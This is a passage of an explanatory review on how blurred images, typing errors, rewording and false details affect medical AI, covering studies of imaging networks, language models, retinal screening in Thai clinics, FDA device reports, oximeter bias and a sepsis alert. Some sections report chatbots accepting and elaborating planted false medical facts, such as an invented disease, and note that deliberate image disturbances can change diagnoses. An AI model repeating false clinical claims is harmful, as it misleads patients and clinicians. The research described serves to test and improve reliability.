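Seven radiologists also marked the most suspicious areas in 120 of the examinations. For soft tissue changes, blurring only the parts outside these areas harmed the networks' performance about as much as blurring the whole image. The networks relied on fine detail in places the radiologists did not find suspicious. A radiologist who checks the suspicious area can therefore judge it soundly, but may not find out why the network went wrong.

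These results rest on only 62 cancerous breasts, and the researchers did not count how often a radiologist and a network misjudged the same patient. Studies of everyday photographs have made this comparison. Dodge and Karam (2017), in *A Study and Comparison of Human and Deep Learning Recognition Performance Under Visual Distortions*, found that people recognised blurred and noisy pictures better than networks did, and that their errors had little overlap at high levels of distortion. *Comparing deep neural networks against humans* (2017) also reports that people's and networks' mistakes became less alike as the images got worse. Both studies used networks that are now old, and people recognise a blurred dog much more easily than a faint tumour.

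Makino and colleagues' results support using a radiologist as a check when soft tissue changes are blurred, but not when microcalcifications are. A scaphoid fracture is probably more like the microcalcifications, because seeing it also depends on fine detail. A doctor who notices the blur can still order another X-ray, but some disturbances are too small to see. According to *The risks of artificial intelligence* (2024), deliberately created disturbances of this kind can change a diagnosis, for example from a benign skin lesion to a malignant one.

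## Experiments with errors in clinical notes and patient messages

A heart rate recorded as 98 instead of 96 is only slightly wrong, and a network whose output changes slowly with its input gives nearly the same prediction for both. In text, the number of wrong letters is a poor guide to how much the meaning has changed. Leaving "no" out of "no chest pain" reverses the meaning, but "sevre chset pian" is still easy to read as "severe chest pain".

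The neural networks that process clinical notes and patient messages are mostly language models, which train on very large amounts of text to predict a missing or next word from its context. Developers adapt them to tasks such as sorting notes by diagnosis or answering patients' questions. Chatbots such as ChatGPT also run on language models.

### Misspelt, sound-alike and missing words

By 2021, language models had outscored people on some tests of clinical text, but the test texts were clean. Moradi, Blagec and Samwald (2021), in *Deep learning models are not robust against noise in clinical text*, added errors to characters and words across several tasks. Performance fell even with small amounts of noise, although people could often still understand the text. Some later models tolerated a little more noise. Xu, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Clinical NLP with Attention-Based Deep Learning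 for Multi-Disease Prediction*, predicted diseases from hospital notes with 77.8% accuracy. Accuracy stayed fairly steady up to 10% noise but fell below 67% at 20%. They barely describe the noise they used.

A larger test gave a more favourable result. In *Performance of Large Language Models Under Input Variability in Health Care Applications*, Joshi, Mehta and colleagues (2026) tested a GPT model, a Llama model and BlueBERT, an older, smaller medical model. They added typing errors, replaced words with sound-alikes (such as "decease" for "disease"), or deleted words. Each type of error was tested at three levels, ranging from 10% to 30% for sound-alikes and from 10% to 50% for the other two.

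Of 270 results, 56% were better than with clean text or less than 5% worse, 39% were moderately worse, and 5.6% showed performance falling by more than half. These proportions differ by task.

| Task | Better | Less than 5% worse | 5% to 50% worse | More than half lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judging the sentiment of tweets | 6 | 37 | 53 | 12 |
| Naming the disease type in a medical abstract | 13 | 58 | 34 | 3 |
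| Answering questions about a medical note | 19 | 18 | 17 | 0 |

Tweets account for 12 of the 15 collapses. A tweet is short, so deleting half its words can leave almost nothing to classify. On the two medical tasks, 67% of the results were stable or better, so the models look sturdier on medical text than they do from the headline figure.

But the 270 results come from only 72 distinct combinations of model, task, error and level. Joshi and colleagues scored each classification test in four ways and each question-answering test in three, and counted every score. With one score per combination, the share that improved falls from 14% to 7%. Four combinations collapsed, all after deletions. This makes sense because deleting a word removes information that a misspelling would partly preserve.

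Some of the improvements are also doubtful. One abstract described carcinoma of the gallbladder, and the dataset's correct answer was "digestive system disease". The model answered "neoplasm", meaning a tumour, which is also true. When the researchers corrupted the words "carcinoma" and "cancer", the model lost the most important fact in the text, but it gave the expected answer and its score rose.

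The scores also don't show how many individual answers changed. For the questions about notes, they depend on the words an answer shares with a reference answer, so, like the caption scores for scans, they can fail to detect when an answer's meaning is reversed.

In *When Large Language Models Fail in Healthcare* (2026), accuracy fell from 98–99% to 94–95% when the researchers changed the sentence structure. The paper calls this decrease slight, but the error rate rose from 1–2% to 5–6%. Both models in that test, GPT-3.5 and BioBERT, were already several years old.

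### Why some typing errors do no harm

Before a language model processes a sentence, software splits it into tokens, which are common words or pieces of rarer ones. A typing error can break a familiar word into unusual pieces. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning*, measured the effect on general, non-medical questions. They either changed one character in 10% of the words or left the words intact and inserted fillers such as "um".

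On school mathematics problems, the accuracy of one model, Qwen3.5-9B, fell from 84.5% to 70.6% when the researchers replaced letters with those on neighbouring keys, and to 56.9% when they swapped adjacent letters. With fillers it was 84.0%, so extra length did not explain the drops. The models gave disproportionate attention to the fragments of misspelled words. Attention is the weighting that determines how much each token affects the processing of the others. Spell-checking the text or asking the model to repair it did not reliably restore accuracy.

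However, fragmentation does not fully explain the loss of accuracy. In a smaller test with another model, swapped letters broke up the text as much as wrong keys did but reduced accuracy only about a quarter as much. The loss also depends on whether the rest of the text contains the same information. Accuracy fell much less on yes/no questions about a passage than on mathematics problems, where most failures involved numbers. If a problem gives a number only once and someone mistypes it, a person cannot recover it either.

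Medical descriptions often contain several clues to the same conclusion. A description of chest pain, sweating and an aching left arm still suggests a heart attack if one of the three symptoms is illegible. Similarly, many small weights protect a network better than one large one. *Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?* (2026) reports a test in which 20% of the characters were wrong. A small model changed at most 3% of its decisions on triage cases, but 28% on a test of whether one sentence follows from another, where a single word can change the answer. A drug dose usually appears only once, so the triage result is no evidence that a model can safely read a misspelt prescription.

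### The same facts in different words

Patients also write in different styles. In *The Medium is the Message*, Gourabathina, Gerych and colleagues (2025) altered about 200 messages in nine ways that should not affect medical advice. The messages were questions from artificial patients with cancer and posts from an online medical forum. The researchers excluded conditions for which the patient's sex matters.

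GPT-4, two versions of Llama 3, and the medical model Palmyra-Med answered each message. The researchers checked whether each answer recommended managing the problem at home, seeing a clinician, or having a test or referral. A model can answer the same message differently by chance, so they submitted the original messages repeatedly and subtracted the changes that occurred even when the message stayed the same. The table shows the remaining changes in percentage points. The last column covers patients who clinicians thought should not manage the problem alone.

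| Change to the message | Advice on self-care changed | Advice on seeing a clinician changed | Wrongly switched to self-care |
|---|---|---|---|
| More dramatic language | 12.9 | 5.4 | 5.9 |
| More uncertain language | 9.8 | 1.8 | 2.3 |
| Gender swapped | 7.8 | 1.7 | 5.1 |
| Gender removed | 7.4 | 2.7 | 3.3 |
| Typing errors | 7.0 | 3.1 | 1.8 |
| Exclamation marks | 6.8 | 2.5 | 3.1 |
| Extra spaces | 6.4 | 0.9 | 3.1 |
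| All lower case | 6.0 | 1.3 | 4.6 |
| All capitals | 5.4 | 2.1 | 2.9 |

Dramatic language had the largest effect, but it is also the change most likely to alter the facts. A patient whose arm "really" hurts may be in more pain. The smaller Llama 3 model, one of the four tested, did this rewriting and could have introduced other changes. Adding extra spaces or capital letters avoids both problems, and it still changed the advice on self-care for about one message in 18.

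Overall accuracy did not change, even though more patients wrongly received advice to stay at home. Other answers must have improved enough to compensate, much as in the Shanghai thyroid experiment.

After the researchers inserted extra spaces, the models' error rate was about 7 percentage points higher for women than for men. For most of the changes, the models were also more likely to wrongly tell women than men not to see a clinician. Removing words such as "she" did not solve this. When the researchers grouped patients by the gender each model guessed from the remaining text, they found similar gaps.

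Gourabathina and colleagues also tested diagnosis on 1,333 written cases, some presented as a conversation between a simulated patient and a doctor. They made seven of the nine changes to these cases, and each one lowered accuracy by 5 to 9 points in every format. Oddly, using capital letters lowered accuracy almost as much as changing the patient's gender, so something else that the altered runs had in common may explain part of the loss.

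### Whether doctors change their advice too

The clinicians in that study judged only the original messages, so it could not show whether their judgments would have changed less than the models' did. Gourabathina, Hao and colleagues (2025), in *The MedPerturb Dataset*, therefore asked people to judge the altered versions as well. They call these readers clinicians, but all 36 were medical students. Three students judged each text, and none saw two versions of the same case.

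The researchers concluded that changes of gender and tone affected the students less than the models. Their evidence is weaker than it looks because they measured stability with mutual information, or how much the answer to one version reveals about the answer to the other. A model that advises every patient against self-care has a mutual information of zero, although its advice never changes. The models in this study almost never recommended self-care and nearly always recommended tests, so they would have scored low even if they had been consistent. The students' recommendations also changed more than the models' when a language model had rewritten the case as a conversation or a summary. With summaries, the students recommended self-care over 30% more often, while the models' recommendations hardly changed.

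*Sense and Sensitivity*, published in September 2026, offers a better comparison. Gourabathina, Zhang and colleagues (2026) recruited ten physicians with an average of 12 years' experience. Three of them read each original case, and their majority vote counted as the correct answer. Physicians and five models then judged versions that changed or removed the patient's gender, or made the tone more dramatic or more uncertain. The rewriting was mild, and one example only added the word "really".

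The new wording might have changed the medical facts, so the researchers repeated the analysis using only cases where the physicians' majority answer stayed the same. The last column shows the results.

| Reader | Accuracy on original cases | Change after rewording, where the physicians' majority was stable |
|---|---|---|
| Physicians | 90.5% | +0.8 points |
| GPT-4o | 91.7% | −3.6 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 89.9% | −13.0 |
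| Llama-3.3-70B | 89.7% | −3.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B | 78.1% | −14.2 |
| MedGemma-27B | 74.2% | −1.3 |

This selection favours the physicians, since it removes the cases in which rewording changed their majority answer and keeps those in which it changed only the models' answers. With all cases included, physicians were nearly as accurate after changes of gender, losing at most 2.4 points on any question. Tone affected them more, and their accuracy on whether to order a test or referral was 92.1% on the original cases and 84.5% on the dramatic ones. GPT-4o's accuracy across the three questions was on average 10.9 points lower when the tone was changed. Part of each difference may come from the mix of cases, because the researchers changed the tone of only the forum posts and cancer messages.

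Physicians change their advice when a patient writes differently, but most of these models change theirs more. MedGemma's advice changed the least, but it was also the least accurate model, so consistency alone is a poor reason to choose a model.

The direction of the errors also differed between the two studies. In the 2025 experiment, altering the messages led models to wrongly advise staying at home more often. In the 2026 study, the models recommended more unnecessary care than physicians did, and rewording often increased this tendency. A hospital can't correct for such errors just by making a model more cautious, because with some models that would cause more unnecessary visits.

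### False details in a note

False facts usually reduce a model's accuracy more than unfamiliar wording does. In *Evaluating LLM Robustness Under Domain-Specific Prompt Perturbations in Public Health Applications* (2026), small language models lost 7.2 points of accuracy when researchers inserted false content, but only 1.4 when they replaced medical terms with everyday ones.

Models may also add new errors to the false fact. Omar, Sorin and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-model assurance analysis showing large language models are highly vulnerable*, planted one invented detail in each of 300 medical questions. HealthDay's *AI Chatbots Easily Misled By Fake Medical Info* lists a blood test called "serum neurostatin" and a "cardiac spiral sign" among these details. One chatbot described the nonexistent Helkand disease as a rare genetic disorder that causes diarrhoea and stops the intestine from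 absorbing food properly.

The six models repeated or elaborated on the invented detail in 50% to 82% of their answers. The average was 66%, and it fell to 44% when the researchers added a one-line caution that the information might be inaccurate. For GPT-4o, the rate fell from 53% to 23%. A caution could also lead a model to doubt a true but unusual fact, such as a rare disease, so a fair test of the caution would include such facts.

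Clinicians are less likely to record an invented disease than to enter a real drug at the wrong dose or paste in another patient's history, as some patients in the American survey of notes reported. These errors are harder to catch because the words are all familiar. A model could in principle detect that "neurostatin" appears in no textbook, but it cannot determine from the note alone that a plausible allergy belongs to someone else.

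A later study, also led by Omar, used more realistic material. The researchers took real hospital discharge notes and inserted one false recommendation into each. According to HLTH's *Mount Sinai Study* (2026), one note advised a patient with bleeding from an inflamed oesophagus to drink cold milk. They also tested false claims in social media posts and simulated cases. The University of Nebraska Medical Center reports 20 models and 3.4 million prompts, while HLTH reports nine models and over a million prompts.

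Reuters' *Medical misinformation more likely to fool AI if source appears legitimate* (2026) reports that the models accepted errors in the discharge notes more often than errors in social media conversations. Giving a doctor's note more weight than an anonymous post is often reasonable, but a hospital model reads mostly doctors' notes, where it is most likely to accept a false statement.

### Whether newer models do better

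Most of these experiments used models that companies had replaced by the time the results appeared. *Sense and Sensitivity* came out in September 2026 and included no models released that year. Tests of newer models give little sign that the problem has gone away.

Omar, Agbareia and colleagues (2025) found in *New Model, Old Risks?* that OpenAI's GPT-5, released in 2025, adopted or elaborated on a planted false detail in 65% of runs, compared with 53% for its predecessor, GPT-4o. With a cautionary instruction, GPT-5's rate was 7.67%, compared with the 23% that GPT-4o had reached with a warning. GPT-5 could evidently avoid most of these errors but did not do so by default.

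The same researchers gave GPT-5 descriptions of 500 emergency patients and changed only a social or demographic label. GPT-5 recommended mental-health screening for every patient with certain LGBTQIA+ labels, while GPT-4o had recommended it for 41% to 73% of patients in comparable groups.

The most recent leading model in the typing experiments is GPT-5.4, from 2026. Zhu and colleagues tested it with and without extended reasoning, in which the model works through a problem at length before answering. The table shows average accuracy on their four sets of general questions when 10% of the words contained errors.

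| Model | Clean text | Neighbouring keys | Swapped letters |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 87.8% | 79.8% | 81.8% |
| GPT-5.4, no extended reasoning | 90.8% | 81.5% | 85.8% |
| GPT-5.4, extended reasoning | 90.5% | 75.8% | 81.8% |

GPT-5.4 is more accurate than GPT-4o on clean text, but it lost 5 to 15 points when the text contained errors, compared with 6 to 8 for GPT-4o. Extended reasoning made the loss larger. The questions included mathematics problems that depend on single numbers, so the losses on triage messages would probably be smaller.

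Among small models, the larger ones seem to be less affected by typing errors. In *Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?*, severe typing errors changed 16% of the decisions of a model with 0.8 billion adjustable weights, 8% for one with 4 billion and 6% for one with 9 billion. This matters to hospitals that run a small model on their own computers to keep patient data on site.

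None of these tests covers the stronger models released later in 2026, which may do better. In Mount Sinai's *Can Medical AI Lie?*, Omar recommends that hospitals use his group's dataset to measure how often a model passes on a false claim, and repeat the test with each new generation of models.

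## What goes wrong when deployed systems meet real patient data

In most experiments so far, researchers chose the errors and knew the original values. In a working clinic, errors come from the lighting, the equipment and the staff, and several can occur at once. Watching a system in use shows which errors happen and who has to deal with them. But observers rarely learn what an incorrect value should have been. They also rarely have a similar clinic without the system to compare against, so they can't be sure which problems the system caused.

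Errors in real patient data also spread between systems. Kristiansen and colleagues describe how Danish record systems automatically pass data to one another, so a false diagnosis entered in one place can reach regional and national databases. Every model that reads one of the copies then receives the same wrong information about the patient. An experiment that flips each entry independently does not reproduce these shared errors.

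### Eye photographs in Thai clinics

Diabetes can damage the retina, the light-sensitive layer at the back of the eye, and eventually cause blindness. Regular photographs of the retina can reveal this damage, called diabetic retinopathy, in time for treatment. Thailand has about 1,500 eye doctors, including 200 retina specialists, for some 4.5 million people with diabetes, so nurses in local clinics take the photographs and send them to a doctor elsewhere.

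Google developed a neural network that judges such a photograph while the patient is still in the clinic. Beede, Baylor and colleagues (2020), in *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics*, observed and interviewed nurses at 11 Thai clinics. Before they had the network, nurses typically emailed normal-looking photographs in batches covering several weeks, and the doctor answered one to two weeks later. Some nurses sent abnormal-looking photographs by instant message and usually waited days for an answer.

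The developers had trained the network on high-quality photographs and designed it to reject any below a quality threshold. Nurses were photographing dozens of patients an hour, often in poor light, and *MIT Technology Review* (2020) reported that the network rejected more than a fifth of their photographs. Beede explains in *Healthcare AI systems that put people at the center* (2020) that blurs and dark areas can hide the parts of the eye needed for a diagnosis.

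When the software rejected a photograph, staff told the patient to see a specialist at another clinic on another day, which was hard for people who had no car or could not easily take time off work. Nurses sometimes spent time retaking or editing the photograph, and they were especially frustrated when they believed it showed a healthy eye. The software also had to upload each photograph, and several clinics had slow internet connections. One nurse told the researchers that patients had been waiting since six in the morning and that the clinic had screened only ten in the first two hours.

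These problems also occur outside Thailand and where no neural network is used. The medical news service MDedge reports an American study in which 42.5% of retinal photographs from primary care were too poor to grade, compared with 14.5% from specialist clinics. Medical assistants took the photographs in primary care, while the specialist clinics employed a trained photographer. A developer who tests a network only on photographs from specialist clinics will therefore underestimate how many it will reject elsewhere.

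### What it costs to refuse a poor photograph

The scaphoid fracture network classified many normal wrists as fractured when the X-rays were blurred, whereas the Thai network rejected poor-quality images without classifying them. This avoids such errors, but someone still has to find out whether the patient is ill.

In a hypothetical clinic, the network rejects the photographs of 200 patients because the image quality is too poor, and 16 of those patients have eye disease that needs treatment. The clinic refers all 200 to a distant specialist, but three in ten referred patients never go, so about 11 of the 16 are seen. If the network had instead graded the poor photographs with a sensitivity of 60% and a specificity of 70%, the clinic would have referred about 65 people, and about 7 of the 16 would have been seen. Referring everyone therefore gets about four more patients treated, but about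 135 more people have to arrange a journey, and nearly all of them don't need treatment.

Calculating accuracy only from the photographs that the network accepted hides the trade-off, because a stricter threshold would make the network look more accurate while more patients had to travel.

Google's researchers changed the procedure during the study. According to Beede, eye specialists began to review the rejected photographs together with the patients' medical records, and patients no longer received an automatic referral. This is a form of deferral, in which a clinician decides a case instead of the model. It moves work from patients to specialists, who are scarce, though they would still read far fewer photographs than if they read them all. It works only if the specialist can see enough in the photograph, for example when only a corner is dark.

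The accuracy results came later, in *Real-time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning* (2022). Raumviboonsuk, Nganthavee and colleagues followed 7,651 patients at nine Thai clinics between December 2018 and March 2020. The network gave its result immediately, and a retina specialist later checked every photograph as a safeguard. The researchers compared the network's and the specialist's judgements with those of another group of retina specialists.

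The network detected 91.4% of patients with sight-threatening disease, and the specialists who checked its work detected 84.8%. Specificity was almost equal, at 95.4% for the network and 95.5% for the specialists. This is good evidence that a network can work with photographs from ordinary clinics, and stronger evidence than a test on stored images would provide.

The study also counted 2,412 referrals, or 31.5% of the patients. Patients were referred for eye disease, poor eyesight or photographs that the network could not grade, so a referral did not necessarily indicate retinopathy. The researchers excluded people whose eyes staff could not photograph. The high accuracy is compatible with the nurses' frustration because sensitivity and specificity don't measure waiting times or wasted journeys.

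### Safety reports to the American regulator

Field studies like the Thai one are rare. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) database of reported problems with medical devices is a wider but much cruder source. Manufacturers must report deaths, serious injuries, and malfunctions that could cause either if they happened again. Doctors and patients can report voluntarily.

A search of the reports from 2015 to October 2021 found 266 that involved devices using machine learning. *From model failure to system harm*, a 2026 review, notes that 16% of them described harm, 9% disruption to care and 4% near misses. Most of the others described hazards that might have hurt someone in different circumstances.

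Problems in acquiring data accounted for 218 of the 266 reports, or 82%. Only 15 of these, or 6% of all reports, concerned data that reached the software with errors, such as scans with missing edges and oxygen readings that seemed too high. In the other 203, the device captured no data at all. Scanners froze, overheated or stopped halfway through. A single model of mammography machine accounted for 184 of the 266 reports.

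The true share of problems caused by wrong data is probably larger than 6%, because staff notice when a scanner stops working but can't report a false value that they took for a real one.

Harm occurred in 43 of the reports. In 23, patients received extra X-rays, mostly because staff had to repeat a scan. Wrong data caused some of the more serious cases. In one, a biopsy marker ended up in the wrong part of the breast because staff had entered incorrect data, and surgeons had to remove the marker. In another, a wrong calibration curve in radiotherapy software gave seven patients more radiation than their doctors intended. This error was systematic, so treating more patients would have increased the damage.

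Only 18 reports concerned how people used a device, but 10 of these (56%) involved harm, compared with 13% of the reports about faults in the device itself. Five came from people who had a heart attack while a home ECG device showed a normal heart rhythm. The device could detect irregular rhythms but not heart attacks. Its input may have been good and its result correct, but a normal rhythm did not rule out a heart attack. At least one of these people delayed going to hospital because of the reading.

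In 11 reports, somebody caught the problem in time, for example by stopping an overdose of insulin or radiation. A nurse who corrects a wrong dose has little reason to report it to a regulator, so the larger number of harm cases, 43, doesn't show that people usually fail to catch errors.

Later searches found more reports, but these were not much more informative. Babic, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices*, linked 943 reports from 2010 to 2023 to devices that use AI. Two products, a machine that identifies microbes and a home blood glucose meter, accounted for 594 of them. The researchers write that fewer than five devices accounted for over 98% of the reports, but the four most-reported product types in their table add up to only 82%.

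None of the 943 reports gave the location of the event, and 73% did not state whether the person reporting was a health professional. Two reports were classified as deaths, but according to their text, the device had not caused either death. The reporting form also has no suitable category for some of the most important AI failures. For example, a model may gradually become less accurate because a hospital's patients have changed, which is not a malfunction in the usual sense.

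It is often unclear whether AI contributed to a problem. *Artificial intelligence related safety issues associated with FDA medical device reports* (2024) examined 429 reports about devices that contain AI. AI might have contributed in 108 reports (25%), and another 148 (35%) did not contain enough information to tell. According to *Current challenges and the way forwards for regulatory databases of artificial intelligence*, researchers also have to pick out the relevant devices by hand, because regulators' systems for naming devices have no codes for AI.

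Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, found that manufacturers had recalled (corrected or withdrawn) 43 of 903 AI devices by August 2024. The researchers conclude that problems with use most often triggered recalls, but the margin is tiny. Twelve of the recalled devices had a reported problem with use, 11 had a software problem and 10 had a problem with the output, and any of these devices may have been recalled for a different reason.

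Of the 43 recalled devices, 22 had no matching report in the American database or in the safety notices of 18 European countries. A device without reports may therefore have problems that nobody has reported. These sources also can't give a rate of harm, because nobody records how many times doctors used each device without trouble. Evidence from patient outcomes is even scarcer. Lunde (2026), in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, found only three devices that had been tested this way.

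### Oximeters that read too high

Errors in pulse oximeter readings are common, and researchers can check them against a much more reliable value because intensive care units routinely take blood samples from an artery. A pulse oximeter clips onto a finger and shines red and infrared light through it. Blood absorbs the two kinds of light differently depending on how much oxygen it carries, and the device uses the difference to estimate oxygen saturation. Skin pigment also affects the light, which can make the estimate wrong.

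In *The impact of skin tone on performance of pulse oximeters* (2026), Martin, Doidge and colleagues compared the two measurements in 903 patients in English intensive care units. They tested five fingertip oximeters that the National Health Service had given to people with COVID-19 to use at home, and measured each patient's skin tone with an instrument. On average, the oximeters read 0.6 to 1.5 percentage points higher in patients with darker skin than in those with lighter skin.

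Such a small shift can hide many dangerously low values. Under the home scheme, people were to seek medical help at a reading of 94% or below and go to an emergency department at 92% or below. The table shows how often an oximeter read above 94% when the true saturation was 92% or lower.

| Skin tone | Best oximeter | Worst oximeter |
|---|---|---|
| Lighter | 1.2% | 26.9% |
| Darker | 7.6% | 62.2% |

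A calculation shows why the effect is so large. Suppose a patient's true saturation is 92% and the oximeter's random error has a standard deviation of 2 points. If the oximeter also reads 0.5 points too high on average, it will show more than 94% about 23% of the time. If it reads 2 points too high, it will do so 50% of the time. The extra 1.5 points is less than the typical random error, yet it more than doubles the number of missed cases. Martin and colleagues found that the accuracy measure used in manufacturing standards barely reflected the difference between skin tones, because it combines random and systematic error and the random part was much larger.

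*Accuracy and Bias of Pulse Oximetry in the Intensive Care Unit* reports large random errors in three oximeters but no clear evidence of a bias from skin tone. However, its estimates were very uncertain, and its conclusions allow for a small bias like the one Martin and colleagues measured. They also deliberately recruited more patients with darker skin, so their evidence on skin tone is probably better.

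Subtracting a fixed amount, based on the average error, from Black patients' pulse oximeter readings would correct the lowest readings too little. *Racial Disparities in Pulse Oximetry Cannot Be Fixed With Race-Based Correction* (2022) reports that oximeters read 2.60 points too high on average in Black patients and 1.71 points too high across all patients, but that the racial gap grew as the reading fell. Race is also a rough guide to skin tone, which varies a great deal within any group.

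A model that uses these readings also takes in their errors. Martins, Matos and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Impact of Pulse Oximetry Bias in Machine Learning*, measured the effect in 34,252 American intensive care patients who had an oximeter reading and a blood sample measurement within five minutes of each other. They trained each model twice, once with the oximeter reading and once with the blood sample value, and kept everything else the same. The models were logistic regression and XGBoost, not neural networks.

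When the oximeter read at least 3 points too high, the XGBoost model's sensitivity for death in hospital was 63% with the blood value and 59% with the oximeter reading, so using the oximeter would miss four more of every 100 deaths in this group. The model's overall accuracy in the group was still higher with the oximeter, because the falsely high readings led it to predict survival more often, and most patients survive. The AUC hardly changed in most comparisons.

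The loss was modest because oxygen saturation was only one of more than 20 inputs, many of which also reflect how ill a patient is. A model that decides who needs extra oxygen would depend far more on oxygen saturation. Martins and colleagues also grouped the readings by the size of the error, whatever its cause, so the result is not a direct test of skin tone. When they compared racial groups, the difference for Black patients was not statistically significant.

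Training on oximeter readings did not remove the problem. During training, a model can adjust to an error that is the same for everybody, such as thermometers that all read half a degree low. But when the error varies from patient to patient, a reading of 94% can mean a true value of 94% in one patient and 90% in another, and the model has to treat both patients the same way unless other data in the record distinguishes them.

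In *Bias in vital signs?*, models predicted patients' ethnicity with an AUC of 0.72 from oximeter readings and 0.60 from oxygen saturation measured in arterial blood. A network might therefore learn to interpret oximeter readings differently for different groups, but this would help only if the outcomes it learned from were correct. If doctors had recorded "no oxygen needed" because the same oximeter read too high, the network would learn to repeat their mistake.

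There is little evidence from neural networks themselves. *Machine learning based algorithms to impute PaO2 from SpO2 values* tested a network that estimates the pressure of oxygen in arterial blood from oximeter data. Its typical error was 88.7 in Black patients and 84.6 in White patients, presumably in millimetres of mercury. The difference is small compared with either error, and both errors are about as large as a healthy person's arterial oxygen pressure.

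Oximeter error is particularly hard for a clinician to catch when checking a model's prediction, because the clinician normally looks at the same oximeter. A falsely reassuring reading of 95% can mislead them both. *Analysis of Discrepancies Between Pulse Oximetry and Arterial Oxygen Saturation Measurements*, which covers 87,971 patients, found that low oxygen hidden by a higher reading was associated with later organ damage and death. This does not prove that the false readings caused the deaths, but it does suggest that a doctor should take an arterial sample when a patient looks sicker than the oximeter reading would indicate, even if a model's prediction is consistent with the reading.

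### The sepsis alert and the pandemic

Clinicians can notice a fault more easily when it causes many false alarms. The best-known example is an alert for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, that the software company Epic Systems built into its electronic records. The alert used a form of logistic regression rather than a neural network, but it is relevant because any model that learns from past patients can fail when new patients differ from them.

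The sepsis alert performed poorly even under ordinary conditions. Wong and colleagues (2021) tested it on hospital patients in Michigan and found an AUC of 0.63, not far above chance, while the company had reported at least 0.73. Differences in patients, record-keeping or the definition of sepsis could each explain part of the gap, but comparing the two AUCs doesn't show how much each contributed.

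In the weeks after hospitals admitted their first COVID-19 patients, sepsis alerts more than doubled relative to the number of patients. COVID-19 can cause a fever and fast breathing, as bacterial sepsis does, so the sepsis model could not easily distinguish the two. This was a distribution shift, so checking the records for wrong values would not have revealed it.

Finlayson and colleagues described in 2021 how the University of Michigan's hospital switched the alert off in April 2020 because of the false alarms. They argue that clinicians who use a model every day can often detect a shift when its output stops matching what they see in their patients, but that the hospital needs people with the authority to act on their reports. They also list less dramatic causes of a shift, such as new equipment, a new system of diagnosis codes, or a change in how doctors order tests.

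The pandemic was an unusually easy test of this safeguard because everyone in the hospital knew that the patients had changed, and the model's errors appeared on the staff's screens as extra alerts. If a new thermometer had read half a degree too low, the same model would probably have produced fewer alerts. A doctor who receives no alert has nothing to disagree with, and would have to suspect sepsis independently to find out that the model had missed it.

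Too many false alarms can also make clinicians less effective as a safeguard. *AI Can Help Patients—but Only If Doctors Understand It* reports that staff at Duke University's hospital had learned to dismiss the pop-up warnings from an earlier, simpler sepsis system. Duke's researchers replaced it with a deep learning model (a neural network with many layers) and sent its alerts to a small group of rapid response nurses, who then contacted the doctors. A nurse who follows up every alert is more likely to notice when the model starts to go wrong than a doctor who closes the warnings unread.

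## When a clinician and a model together should do better than either

Suppose a doctor examines the 62-year-old woman whose temperature of 38.4 °C appears in her record as 36.0 °C. Her forehead feels hot, so the doctor has evidence that the network lacks and can reasonably treat its predicted risk of 31% as too low. Combining the two judgements should help whenever the clinician has information the model lacks, or when the two make different errors with the same information. But someone also has to recognise which to trust for each patient.

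### The broken leg

The standard example comes from a 1954 book by the psychologist Paul Meehl, which *The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making* (Recht, 2025) re-examines. A formula gives Professor Glotz a 90% chance of going to the cinema on a Friday. An observer who knows Glotz has broken his leg puts the chance near zero, but the formula has no input for broken legs.

Meehl accepted that people can notice such exceptions, but he insisted on counting how often they are right. Glotz goes to the cinema on 90 of every 100 Fridays. If an observer predicts that he will stay at home on 30 of them, at least 20 of those predictions are wrong. Predicting that he will always go produces only 10 errors. An observer who predicts too many exceptions therefore does worse than the formula, even if some of the exceptions are real.

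Reviews mostly favour formulas over clinicians. *Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (Grove, Zald and colleagues, 2000) found that formulas were about 10% more accurate than clinicians on average in studies of health and behaviour. *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures* (Grove and Meehl, 1996), an earlier summary of the same review, counted 136 studies. The formula was clearly better in 64, the two were about equal in 64, and the clinicians were clearly better in 8. A clear difference meant, for example, that one side was right 60% of the time and the other 50%.

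The clinicians usually had all the formula's information and more. In a 1943 study that Grove and Meehl describe, college counsellors predicted students' grades from interviews, personality tests and an eight-page form. They did no better than an equation with two inputs, an aptitude score and the student's school grades.

This is weaker evidence against combining the two than against relying on clinicians alone, because the studies compared a clinician with a formula and did not test a team. The review also left out studies in which each side had information that the other lacked, which is where a team has most to gain. Grove and Meehl accept that a clinician's rating can be an input to a formula. They dismiss the reply that clinicians "use both" because a dental school can't both admit and reject the same applicant, but that objection applies only to yes/no decisions.

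Recht argues that formulas win almost by definition, because researchers judge both sides on their average score. Take all the patients whose recorded data are identical, and suppose that a share q of them deteriorate. If someone predicts a risk of p for each of them, the average squared error (the Brier score) is:

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = q(1 − q) + (p − q)²

The average squared error of a prediction is lowest when the predicted probability equals the actual rate of the outcome. If 30% of patients with the same recorded data deteriorate, nobody who has only that data can do better than to predict 30% for all of them. A clinician who follows a hunch and gives half of them 10% and the other half 50% raises the average error from 0.21 to 0.25, unless the hunch reflects something outside the record.

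The argument assumes that the data will keep the same meaning, and a new kind of error breaks this assumption. If nurses start to enter 36.0 °C for patients whose temperature they haven't taken, more of the patients with that reading will have a fever, and the old value of q will be too low. Recht adds that medical risk scores can stay unchanged for decades, although they become ineffective within years.

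### When overruling a model pays

If a clinician making a yes/no decision accepts the model's answer whenever it matches their own, they can improve on the model only for patients on whom the two disagree. Here is a hypothetical group of 1,000 patients.

| Who is right | Patients |
|---|---|
| Both | 750 |
| Only the model | 130 |
| Only the clinician | 70 |
| Neither | 50 |

The model is right for 88% of the patients and the clinician for 82%. Suppose the clinician overrules the model for 80 of the 200 disputed patients. If 45 of these decisions are right, the team is right for 89% of all patients, more than the model alone. If only 30 are right, the team's accuracy falls to 86%, and the hospital would do better using the model alone.

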